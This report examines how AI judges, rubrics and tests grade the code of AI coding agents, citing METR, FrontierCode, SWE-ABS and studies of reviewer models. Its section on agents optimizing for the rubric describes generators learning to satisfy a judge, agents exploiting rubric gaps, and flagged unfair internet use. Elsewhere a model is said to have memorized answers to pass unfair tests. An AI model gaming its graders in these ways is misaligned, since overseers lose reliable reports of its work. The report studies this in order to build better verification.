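Design quality and originality count for more, because Claude's pages were usually competent but bland.

Criteria alone don't define how good a page has to be to earn a high score. Rajasekaran calibrated the evaluator by showing it examples with detailed score breakdowns, which brought its grades closer to Rajasekaran's preferences and reduced drift between rounds.

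The evaluator opens the live page in a browser, clicks through it, takes screenshots, scores each criterion and writes a critique. The generator reads the critique, then either refines the design or abandons it for a different one. A run has 5 to 15 rounds and can last four hours. In one run, Rajasekaran asked for a website for a Dutch art museum. The ninth version was a polished, dark landing page, much as expected. In the tenth round, the generator discarded that design and built a three-dimensional room with paintings on the walls and doorways leading to other galleries. Rajasekaran had not seen the generator produce anything like it in a single pass.

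Some of the improvement in the designs came from telling the generator the criteria for good design, which doesn't require an evaluator. The generator's first versions, made before any feedback, were already noticeably better than pages made without the criteria.

### The game maker

To build complete applications, Rajasekaran added a planner, an agent that expands a short request into a full specification. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agree on what will count as "done". The evaluator then uses the running program as a customer would, and grades its depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The stage fails if any grade is below its minimum. One stage had 27 criteria.

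Rajasekaran gave this system and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program that lets people make retro video games. Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design* reports that the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full system took six hours and cost $200.

The single agent's program looked reasonable until Rajasekaran tried to play a game in it. Characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to input. The game worked in the full system's version, with some minor flaws, and the editing tools were better.

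The evaluator clearly helped find faults. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, an outside summary, gives the example of a tool that should have filled a rectangle with tiles but placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging. But this is an ordinary defect that a conventional test could have caught. The most striking difference between the two programs was that one could run a game and the other couldn't, which isn't a matter of taste either.

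The comparison also can't show how much the evaluator contributed. The planner had expanded the request to 16 features, so the two programs weren't built to the same specification. For $200, a team could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best result, although a person or a program would have had to choose it.

Rajasekaran later simplified the system by removing parts one at a time. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary for work the generator could do reliably, but it still helped with harder work. In a music program that cost $124 to build, the evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the recording button didn't record.

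### What the evaluator needed from a person

The evaluator was a poor tester at first. It would find a real problem, judge it unimportant, and approve the work. It also tested the obvious uses of a program and neglected the unusual ones. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions to correct them. The grading seemed reasonable after several rounds of these revisions.

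This procedure makes the evaluator agree more closely with one particular person. InfoQ's summary of the work, *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026), similarly says that people still matter for calibrating the scores at the start and for checking quality.

Even after tuning, some of the remaining problems were ones that a judge of subjective quality is supposed to catch. The game maker didn't make it clear that users should create their characters before building a level, and Rajasekaran had to work this out by trying things. A sharing screen could fail in the same way if every control worked but the manager still wasn't sure who would see the folder. A more basic limit is that Claude can't hear, so its feedback on the music program was less useful for judging whether the music was any good.

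The scores were also an imperfect guide to which version to keep. Later designs were usually better, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last one.

This evidence comes from one engineer's account of their own system, with no blind comparison or ratings from a second person. It is good evidence that a model judge can push designs in a direction that the person who tuned it likes. The account doesn't include how often the judge approves designs that person would reject, which a team would need to know before running the pipeline unattended.

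### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Open-source maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, make subjective judgments about code quality every day. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a study comparing maintainers' decisions with test results. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a version of the SWE-bench benchmark that people had checked for unfair tests.

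METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Sphinx, a documentation generator; and pytest, a testing tool. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents and said whether they would merge each one or request changes. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which changes came from people, though a maintainer might have recognized an old change or guessed from the style.

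The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, rejecting about 15 of 47 that had already been accepted into their own projects. METR scored the agents relative to that rate. If maintainers would merge 34% of an agent's attempts, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

On average, the agents' adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points lower than their test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply the underlying averages:

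| | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed the benchmark's tests | about 58% |
| Acceptable to a maintainer | about 23% |
| Acceptable to a maintainer, adjusted | about 33% |

METR assumed that a maintainer would reject every attempt that failed the tests. This seems fair, because in a small check, a valid change failed the tests on only one of 27 issues.

### Style and function

The 24 points include both code quality problems and functional failures. Maintainers rejected some changes because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they didn't fix the reported problem or broke something else. The functional failures show that the tests were too weak, not that taste is hard to automate, and a stronger suite might have caught them.

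The reasons for failure varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed maintainers' review about as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious because the code was badly written but passed the tests. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

The gap also remains when changes with only small flaws count as successes. Maintainers rated how close each change was to being ready to merge. The human-written changes averaged about 90%, so many of the rejected ones probably needed only small corrections. METR then counted a change as a success if it passed the tests and a maintainer rated it above 80%. The agents' scores were still roughly half of their scores on the tests alone.

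The study's limits matter more now than when METR published it. The newest models it tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR says it isn't claiming the agents couldn't pass review, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. A critic like Rajasekaran's evaluator might fix some too. On the other hand, METR told maintainers to ignore whether a change included proper tests, which made review easier for the agents to pass.

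The 68% figure complicates checking a model judge against human opinion. If the maintainers' rejections of human-written changes were pure chance, two maintainers reading the same change would agree only 56% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²). Real maintainers presumably agree more often, since some changes are plainly better than others. But a judge that perfectly copied one maintainer would still sometimes disagree with another, and it would be hard to say which was wrong.

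### How FrontierCode grades a change

In June 2026 the coding-agent company Cognition introduced FrontierCode, a benchmark that is an attempt to write down maintainers' standards. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from 36 projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They kept the requests short, so the agent has to infer much of what a maintainer would want.

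FrontierCode combines several kinds of check:

| What it grades | How |
|---|---|
| Whether the change works | Hidden tests. A model may adapt them if, say, the agent chose a different function name |
| Whether it breaks anything or fails the style checker | Ordinary commands, such as building the project |
| Whether the agent's own tests are meaningful | Run them on the old code, where they have to fail |
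| Scope | Limits on which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change, sometimes with a model checking where the edits fall |
| Code quality | A model grades the change against a written criterion |

Software can check an agent's test for a bug fix without relying on a model's opinion, by running the test on the version that still has the bug. The test should fail there. A test that passes on both versions doesn't test the fix.

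Each criterion is either blocking or non-blocking. A blocking criterion is something for which the maintainer would refuse the change, and it can concern scope or performance as well as correctness. The score works like this:

score = 0 if the change fails any blocking criterion

score = weight of the criteria passed ÷ weight of all criteria, otherwise

A folder-sharing change that exposed one private file would score zero, even if the code was tidy. A change that met every blocking criterion but had confusing names might score 80%.

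### The LOG_WARNING example

One task comes from a C++ project that prints warnings from many places. The agent has to create a single function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning. For a warning that runs over several lines, the maintainer wants all of the text to go through the function:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This link has expired.\n"
              << "Ask the owner for a new one.\n";
```

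Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly (the messages here are invented):

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This link has expired.\n";
std::cerr << "Ask the owner for a new one.\n";
```

Today both versions print the same words in the same place, so no test of the output can distinguish them. But if the team later changes LOG_WARNING to also save warnings to a file, the file will contain the first line of each message but not the second. The maintainer made this a blocking criterion, so the agent's change gets zero.

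This is a good example of a maintainability fault because it is small and real, and tests don't catch it. How it is handled also depends heavily on the maintainer. Another maintainer might have merged the change with a comment, or fixed the second line in less time than it takes to write a criterion. METR's human-written controls suggest that such disagreements are common.

### What the scores mean

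Opus 4.8 scored highest in Lu and colleagues' original comparison, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Later that month, The Decoder reported that the new Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 the same 13.4%, so both scores are presumably for the hardest 50.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on October 27, 2026, describes a harder version. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. If the request mentions a bug and the same bug exists in a similar place nearby, the agent should fix both. For the storage company, an agent that stopped contractors from opening private files should also check whether they can export them.

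Scores fell for every model that Cognition tested on both versions. Five of the eight were:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the highest score in Anthropic's launch comparison. This score and June's 13.4% do not show that agents became nearly four times as good, because the tasks and criteria are different and the 13.4% covers only the hardest third of the first version. The table suggests that progress on a fixed set of tasks may have been greater than the headline scores imply.

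The share of changes a maintainer would merge is at least as high as the 49.1% score, because a change that passes every blocking criterion still loses points for minor faults. If passing changes scored 80% on average, Fable 5.2's pass rate would be about 61%.

People don't achieve 100% either. Lu and colleagues report no score for human contributors, but the changes that projects merged often weren't good enough to serve as the reference solution. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the original human change, and Cognition says its reviews frequently found subtle problems in the originals. In one case, an agent auditing the tasks found a security hole in code that a project had already accepted.

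Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and develops its own models, so it has an interest in how people measure coding agents. But the results don't favor its model SWE-2, which ranked third of the eight on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0. A more practical concern is that outsiders can't judge whether the criteria are reasonable, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent models from training on them.

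FrontierCode evaluates coding agents rather than the models that judge their work. Lu and colleagues say that it produces 81% fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark, but they don't report how often a maintainer reading the same changes would agree with the model's grades. A good test would be to give a current model judge the 296 pull requests from METR's study and count how many of its verdicts match the maintainers'.

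### Judgment recorded in advance

A rubric moves human judgment earlier in the process. Claudio Costa, who maintains the messaging program Mattermost and contributed to FrontierCode, says the benchmark's value comes from "the human experience encoded in its evals". Rajasekaran's evaluator likewise applies one engineer's preferences without the engineer having to be there. Both required someone with good taste to do a lot of work writing down their standards.

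FrontierCode's 150 tasks took more than 6,000 hours to create, or about 40 hours each. This effort is justified for a benchmark, which reuses each rubric for every new model, but a company usually builds a feature once. A reviewer could do 240 ten-minute reviews in 40 hours, so it makes little sense to write a rubric of this quality for a single change.

A company therefore needs criteria that apply to many changes, and these are usually vaguer. The rule "Multi-line warnings must go entirely through LOG_WARNING" is easy to grade but doesn't help evaluate a sharing screen. "The design feels like a coherent whole" applies to every screen the company makes, but a judge needs examples and tuning before its verdicts are reliable.

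A team can partly get around this by turning review comments into rules. The first time someone notices a warning that bypasses LOG_WARNING, they can add a check that searches for direct printing. The check takes a few minutes to write, needs no model and covers every later change. As the rules accumulate, reviewers have less to find. But someone has to notice each problem before the team can write a rule for it, so a team that has stopped looking at its code and screens will stop adding rules.

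Recorded human judgments also go out of date, but a software grader will keep applying them. METR points out that open-source projects may change their standards as agents write and review more of the code. A company might redesign its product or hire developers who find the old conventions confusing.

A person can check for this by grading a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. If 10% of the judge's approvals are now wrong, a monthly sample of 20 approved changes has an 88% chance of including at least one bad approval (1 − 0.9²⁰). If 2% are wrong, the chance is 33%. Sampling is therefore a decent way to notice that the company's taste has changed, but it will often miss rare mistakes.

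### When agents optimize for the rubric

Working for many rounds to raise a score creates another problem, even when the agent does nothing dishonest. A judge's score is partly real quality and partly error. The version with the highest score will tend to be one where the error was favorable. If quality and error both follow bell curves and are unrelated, the expected quality of a design that scores s is

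m + r × (s − m)

where m is the average score and r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. Suppose the average is 60 and half of the variation is error. A final version that scores 90 has an expected quality of 75. A middle version that scores 84 has an expected quality of 72, only three points behind, so a person could easily prefer it. That may be all there was to Rajasekaran's preference for some middle versions.

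The judge's errors do more harm when the generator receives its critiques, because the generator can learn what the judge scores highly. Rajasekaran found that the wording of the criteria influenced the designs in unexpected ways. A phrase saying that the best designs are "museum quality" made the designs start to look alike, even though the rubric rewarded originality. The designs also tended to become more complicated with each round as the generator responded to feedback.

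A higher effort setting doesn't always produce code that scores higher on a rubric. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per FrontierCode task at its maximum effort setting and scored lower than at the next setting down. Franzen doesn't explain why, but perhaps an agent with more time makes more changes than the maintainer wanted and so fails the scope checks.

Agents can also exploit gaps in a rubric. Lu and colleagues had each task's author play a lazy or hostile programmer and try to get a passing score with a bad solution. They also asked Devin to look for tricks. They then checked that the rubric wasn't too rigid by testing it with a valid solution that looked different from the expected one. Some shortcuts have nothing to do with the rubric's wording. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that this version gives zero to any run flagged for unfair use of the internet,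 such as consulting a source that contains the solution.

Some evidence suggests that training an agent to write better code teaches it more than how to satisfy one version of a rubric. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) says the company made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 of FrontierCode and by 6.2 points on version 2.0, which came out after SWE-2 did. If SWE-2 had mostly learned quirks of version 1.1, its lead should have shrunk on version 2.0. However, the two versions largely share a grading method, so learning to satisfy that kind of grader would raise scores on both.

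A team can check its own pipeline for the same problem by keeping a second rubric hidden from the generator, as StrongDM does with its scenarios. Rajasekaran, by contrast, gave both agents the same criteria. If a design's score rises from 70 to 90 on the visible rubric but stays at 70 on the hidden one, the generator is probably learning to satisfy the judge rather than to design better.

An easier safeguard for anything customers see, such as a sharing screen, is to have the system save every version and show a product manager the best three. Choosing among them takes a few minutes and no knowledge of code, and the product manager can pick a version from the middle of the run if it is better than the last one.

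Code is harder to compare like this, because two versions can look equally tidy but differ in how easy they are to change. The judgments of METR's maintainers and the scores from FrontierCode's rubrics are both predictions of that ease. Neither was checked against what later happened to the code, and only companies' long-term experience can test them. A team can get an early indication by having agents attempt a few likely changes to each version, such as adding a second kind of outside user, and recording how many files the agents edit and how many tests they break. This would measure how easily agents can change the code, which may differ from how easily people can, and it would cover only the changes somebody thought to try.

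## How often automated checks accept wrong code

Several researchers in 2026 estimated how much wrong code gets past a reviewing model, with results ranging from about 1% to 78%. The results differ mostly because the researchers tested different code and used different methods to decide whether it was wrong.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems, and an agent's patch counts as a solution if it passes the tests attached to the problem. Those tests came with the project's own fix. Developers wrote them to confirm that this fix worked, and had no reason to anticipate every wrong fix that others might submit.

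Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, describe a task to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, so the official fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and passed, though they would fail on a site that stored its password as a number.

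To find such gaps, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write stronger tests in two stages. First, a tool traced which lines of code affect the official fix or depend on it, and GPT-5 wrote tests for any of those lines the existing tests never ran. Second, GPT-5 wrote deliberately wrong fixes that still passed the original tests, and three models voted on whether each one behaved differently from the official fix. When a wrong fix also passed the new tests, GPT-5 wrote another test to catch it.

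The second stage contributed much more than the first. GPT-5's initial tests caught wrong patches on 190 of the 500 problems. Covering the neglected lines raised this to 198, and challenging the tests with wrong fixes raised it to 251. Running a line of code is evidently a weak check on whether it does the right thing. For example, a test could run every line of the folder-sharing feature without trying to open "Salaries".

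Yu and colleagues then retested 11,041 patches from the 30 top-ranked agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed unusual ones. Shen and colleagues later counted the released results for all 39 agents and found that the stronger tests had rejected 2,682 of 14,446 patches (18.6%).

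Those percentages are the share of passing patches that are wrong. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong patches that pass, is higher. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, so out of every 100 attempts, 16.6 were wrong patches that had passed and 21.2 had failed from the start. If all of the failures were wrong too, the original tests accepted

16.6 ÷ (16.6 + 21.2) ≈ 44%

of the agent's wrong attempts. If some of the failures were really correct, the rate was higher still.

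Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests. When Yu and colleagues repeated the exercise on 150 problems from the more difficult SWE-bench Pro, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Making tests stricter can also make them unfair. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 problems, found 53 problems whose tests required some incidental detail of the official fix, and repaired those tests. Excluding those 53 problems instead would reduce the rejections from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2%.

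The original tests had the same fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

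In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow. One test requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covers a single bug, but the tests check fixes for three.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of the 500 problems were flawed. METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as a rejection, so its estimate of how often maintainers would accept agents' work may be slightly too low.

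An agent can also pass an unfair test because it has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that wasn't in the description, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of Django.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, but in July it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. An automated audit flagged 200 tasks, and human reviewers flagged 249.

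VentureBeat reported that an audit by Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, found that SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. A language model labeled the solutions as correct or wrong, so these figures depend on the accuracy of its labels.

### A reviewing model after the tests

Teams that know their tests are weak often have a model review each change that passes. Shen and colleagues measured how much this helps, using 90 patches that agents had submitted for Django problems. All had passed the original tests. After rechecking the verdicts of the stronger SWE-ABS tests, the researchers classed 55 of the patches as wrong and 35 as correct.

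Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The models were Opus, the strongest, and the cheaper Sonnet and Haiku. The reviewer received the original problem report and a copy of Django with the patch applied. It could run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and could not see the official fix or the tests used for scoring. It was instructed to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

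| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Average cost of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 4.4 cents |
| Opus | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 9.5 cents |
| Opus | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 4.7 cents |
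| Haiku | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 0.8 cents |

Every model caught more wrong patches at high effort than at low. For Opus, nearly all of the gain came between low and medium effort, and it caught only one more patch at high than at medium. Only the Opus part of the experiment followed a plan registered in advance, so the comparisons between models are less reliable.

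At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches without the written reasoning that normally comes before its answer, and six of those patches were wrong. Whenever any of the models skipped this reasoning, it approved the patch.

Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect that made the patch wrong. The reviewer may have treated the defect as outside the request. A pipeline that uses only the verdict would discard these comments, so it might be worth sending any approval that mentions a specific defect to a person or another check.

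Django's code is public, and Opus had evidently seen many of the official fixes in training. Given only the problem report, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that the report didn't contain. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for problems whose fix it remembered completely, but only 31% for problems whose fix it remembered in part. It may have compared patches with the fix it remembered instead of checking them against the request, or those problems may have been harder to review. The rates could be different on a company's private code.

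### Whether the wrong patches were really wrong

Shen and colleagues' results depend on an answer key derived from the official fixes, and they changed 11 of its 90 labels after rechecking them all against written rules. They relabeled eight patches from wrong to correct, seven because the failing test required a detail such as a specific function name or message wording, and one because the test was broken. They relabeled the other three from correct to wrong because the official fix handled some input that the patch did not.

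There is a larger doubt about the 55 patches still counted as wrong, because the problem report clearly required the behavior that the stronger test checks for only six of them. For 32 it did not, for 14 it was unclear, and the other three had no failing test to assess. People could disagree about the Django password case, for example. The request, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention passwords stored as numbers, but a developer whose site stopped working would probably call that a bug.

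The table shows what Opus did with these groups at high effort.

| Did the report require the tested behavior? | Wrong patches | Accepted by Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 1 |
| Unclear | 14 | 7 |
| No | 32 | 17 |
| No failing test to assess | 3 | 0 |

Excluding the 32 disputed patches, Opus accepted 8 of the remaining 23, or 35%. That is better than 45% but still poor for a final check, and the sample is too small to give a precise rate. If the disputed patches were counted as acceptable, Opus would have wrongly rejected 15 of them, so its false acceptance rate would fall but its false rejection rate would rise.

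Claude Opus 5.5, rather than a person, made these judgments about what the reports required, although it was one of the models under test. It also drafted the paper. Two of the three human authors work on Trust My Bot, a tool that uses an AI reviewer to check changes, so they have an interest in such reviewers looking useful. Their conclusion that no setting was a strong gate runs against that interest.

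### How many wrong changes get through

To see what these error rates mean for the changes a team releases, let w be the share of incoming changes that are wrong, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. The share of accepted changes that are wrong is

w × a ÷ (w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − r))

By Shen and colleagues' count, the stronger tests rejected 16.7% of the Django patches that had passed the original ones. With that share of wrong patches and Opus reviewing at high effort, 1,000 incoming changes would divide like this:

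| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct changes | 785 | 48 | 833 |
| Wrong changes | 76 | 91 | 167 |
| Total | 861 | 139 | 1,000 |

About 9% of the accepted changes are wrong (76 out of 861), compared with 16.7% without review. The reviews would cost about $120, or $1.30 for each wrong change stopped, so the reviewer is well worth having even though it still accepts many wrong changes. At the same rates, the two-person team that merged 931 changes in November would have released about 82 wrong ones.

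The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If half of the incoming changes were wrong, about a third of the accepted ones would be. But of the 60 patches that Shen and colleagues originally sampled as wrong, only 20 failed a test of something the report required or may have required. If only those count as wrong, about 6% of incoming changes and about 2.5% of accepted ones are wrong, excluding faults that even the stronger tests missed.

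### Whether a second reviewer helps

Monperrus's proposal to require approval from several agents works best if their mistakes are unrelated. If they are, two reviewers with these error rates would both accept a wrong change only 20% of the time (0.45 × 0.45), and about 4% of accepted changes would be wrong. If the reviewers missed exactly the same faults, they would still both accept a wrong change 45% of the time.

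In Shen and colleagues' data, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. Both models accepted 21 of the 55, or 38%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 13, and the largest possible overlap was 26. Requiring approval from both would therefore have lowered the share of accepted changes that are wrong from about 9% to a little over 8%.

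These two models come from the same family, which probably increases the overlap. The disputed labels also increase it, because two good reviewers should both accept a correct patch that was labeled wrong.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models from different companies each write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. The models were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex coding agent. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's. The reviewer couldn't run any code and had to return either the original program or a corrected version.

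| Writer | Reviewer | Failing solutions fixed | Working solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Codex fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, so a model can correct many of its own mistakes on a second look. Claude fixed five more, but it was also better at these problems, so the experiment can't show whether the gain came from using a different model or a stronger one. On Claude's failures, Codex did no better than Claude, and it broke so many working solutions that its reviews did more harm than good.

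The mistakes were not independent either. After Claude reviewed Codex's programs, they failed on 21% of the problems Codex had originally got wrong and 6% of those Codex had got right. Part of the difference may be that a reviewer can leave a working solution alone. The study gives no false acceptance rate because the reviewers rewrote programs instead of accepting or rejecting them, and at least one "fix" only removed formatting that had stopped the grader from reading the answer. The results still suggest that the truth lies between the two extremes.

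Other research suggests that different models' mistakes are closer to fully overlapping than to independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems in five programming languages and found that they often failed on the same inputs. A majority vote among their programs gave less than half the improvement that independent mistakes would have allowed, and no combination beat the best single model. If reviewers' mistakes overlapped as much, adding a second reviewer would cut false acceptance from 45% to about 33% at best.

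More capable models may not solve this problem. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Most of the questions were multiple choice, so some agreement would happen by chance, but larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

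Asking one model repeatedly seems to help least. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), which tests models as reviewers of computer-chip designs, had three models judge each design five times and took each model's majority verdict. All five verdicts were identical more than 90% of the time, and accuracy didn't improve.

### Reviewers that miss very little

Several studies found that models reject code too readily, the opposite of what Shen and colleagues found. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and buggy versions of short Python programs and asked whether each met a written requirement. On average, the models rejected 42% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 61% when they also had to explain each rejection and supply a fix.

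Those averages come from *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), a replication with six newer models. Farrag also audited the answer key and found serious faults. In one of the three benchmarks, the code meant to confirm that programs were correct defined its tests but never ran them, so it passed any program that loaded. That benchmark's 533 program pairs also covered only 91 different tasks, so one faulty program labeled correct could count against a reviewer many times.

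After the audit, the newer models rejected 10.6% of the programs labeled correct when asked for a verdict alone and 16.0% when they also had to explain and fix. Farrag found that these figures were too high because many of the rejected programs were defective, often on unusual inputs such as numbers too large for the program to store. In all, 79 programs that had passed the audit were wrong. Correcting for them lowered the false rejection rates to 3.7% and 5.9%. The false acceptance rate was about 1%.

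Models that reviewed chip designs also missed few bugs. Mahmud showed 12 models 114 pairs of correct and buggy designs, one design at a time, after confirming by simulation which were buggy. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. Their rates of rejecting correct designs varied much more, from 2% to 59%.

A simple change to the instructions prevented much of that over-rejection. Mahmud's standard instructions asked for the verdict before the reason. Telling the models to work through the design and give their reasons first raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by preventing false rejections. With the verdict first, models sometimes contradicted themselves, as when one approved a design and then explained why it was buggy.

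A reviewer can also catch a wrong patch simply because it rejects most patches. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a small Llama model that accepted a wrong Django patch when it was given only the problem report and the patch. The model rejected the patch when it was also given a list of automatically generated warnings, but with the same kind of warnings it also rejected 75.5% of acceptable patches.

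### Why the results differ so much

All three recent studies used Claude Haiku 5.5, so better models don't explain the difference in their results. It accepted at least 51% of the wrong patches in Shen and colleagues' study and missed 3.5% of the bugs in Mahmud's. In Farrag's study, it was one of the six reviewers that together missed about 1% of the bugs.

Farrag and Mahmud used small, self-contained programs with written requirements, while Shen and colleagues used patches to a large system, based on reports that omitted a lot of detail. The disputed labels probably also account for some of the gap.

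The false acceptance rate also depends on which bugs a study uses. Nearly all of the buggy programs in Farrag's and Mahmud's studies failed ordinary tests, while every wrong patch that Shen and colleagues used had already passed some. Suppose that agents produce 1,000 wrong changes and the tests stop 980. A reviewer that checks all 1,000 and misses 10 has a false acceptance rate of 1%. But if those 10 are among the 20 that passed the tests, a reviewer that sees only those 20 accepts half of them.

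An unattended pipeline normally runs its tests before the reviewer checks the code, which is the situation Shen and colleagues studied. Their figures therefore better indicate how much the reviewer adds, even though Farrag and Mahmud had more reliable answer keys. A team that relied on the 1% figure could badly overestimate its protection.

### How a team can audit its own verifiers

Published rates may not apply to a particular company's code, but a team can measure its own, for example by planting known defects in copies of correct changes and counting how many the verifier accepts. If the verifier rejects all 60 planted defects, its false acceptance rate for defects of that kind is probably below 5%, because a verifier with a 5% rate would reject all 60 less than one time in 20.

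Planted defects tend to be too easy to catch, which weakens this method. Mahmud compared real and planted bugs in the same 42 chip designs. The 12 models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones, so a team relying on the planted bugs would have underestimated the miss rate by a factor of three. A planted bug often changes one visible symbol, while a model's own mistake is part of code that looks right throughout. More realistic test defects include faults from the company's past incidents and wrong changes that pass the existing tests, as in Yu and colleagues' method. Deliberate attempts to manipulate a reviewing model need a separate audit, because the model's performance on ordinary bugs doesn't show how it would respond to manipulation.

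Mutation testing, one of the constraints Martin placed on his agents, applies the same idea automatically to a test suite. Each altered copy of the program is called a mutant, and might have "greater than" changed to "greater than or equal to". The score is

mutants detected ÷ (all mutants − mutants that behave the same as the original)

If the tests detect 150 of 200 mutants and 10 of the others don't change the program's behavior, the score is 150 ÷ 190, or 79%. The list of the 40 undetected mutants is more useful than the score, because each one is a specific error that the tests would miss. Someone has to decide which mutants don't change the program's behavior, and Yu and colleagues left this to a vote of three models. Mutation testing can't reveal a missing protection, because it only alters code that exists. If the program has no rule about confidential subfolders, the suite could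 score 100% even though contractors can read the "Salaries" subfolder.

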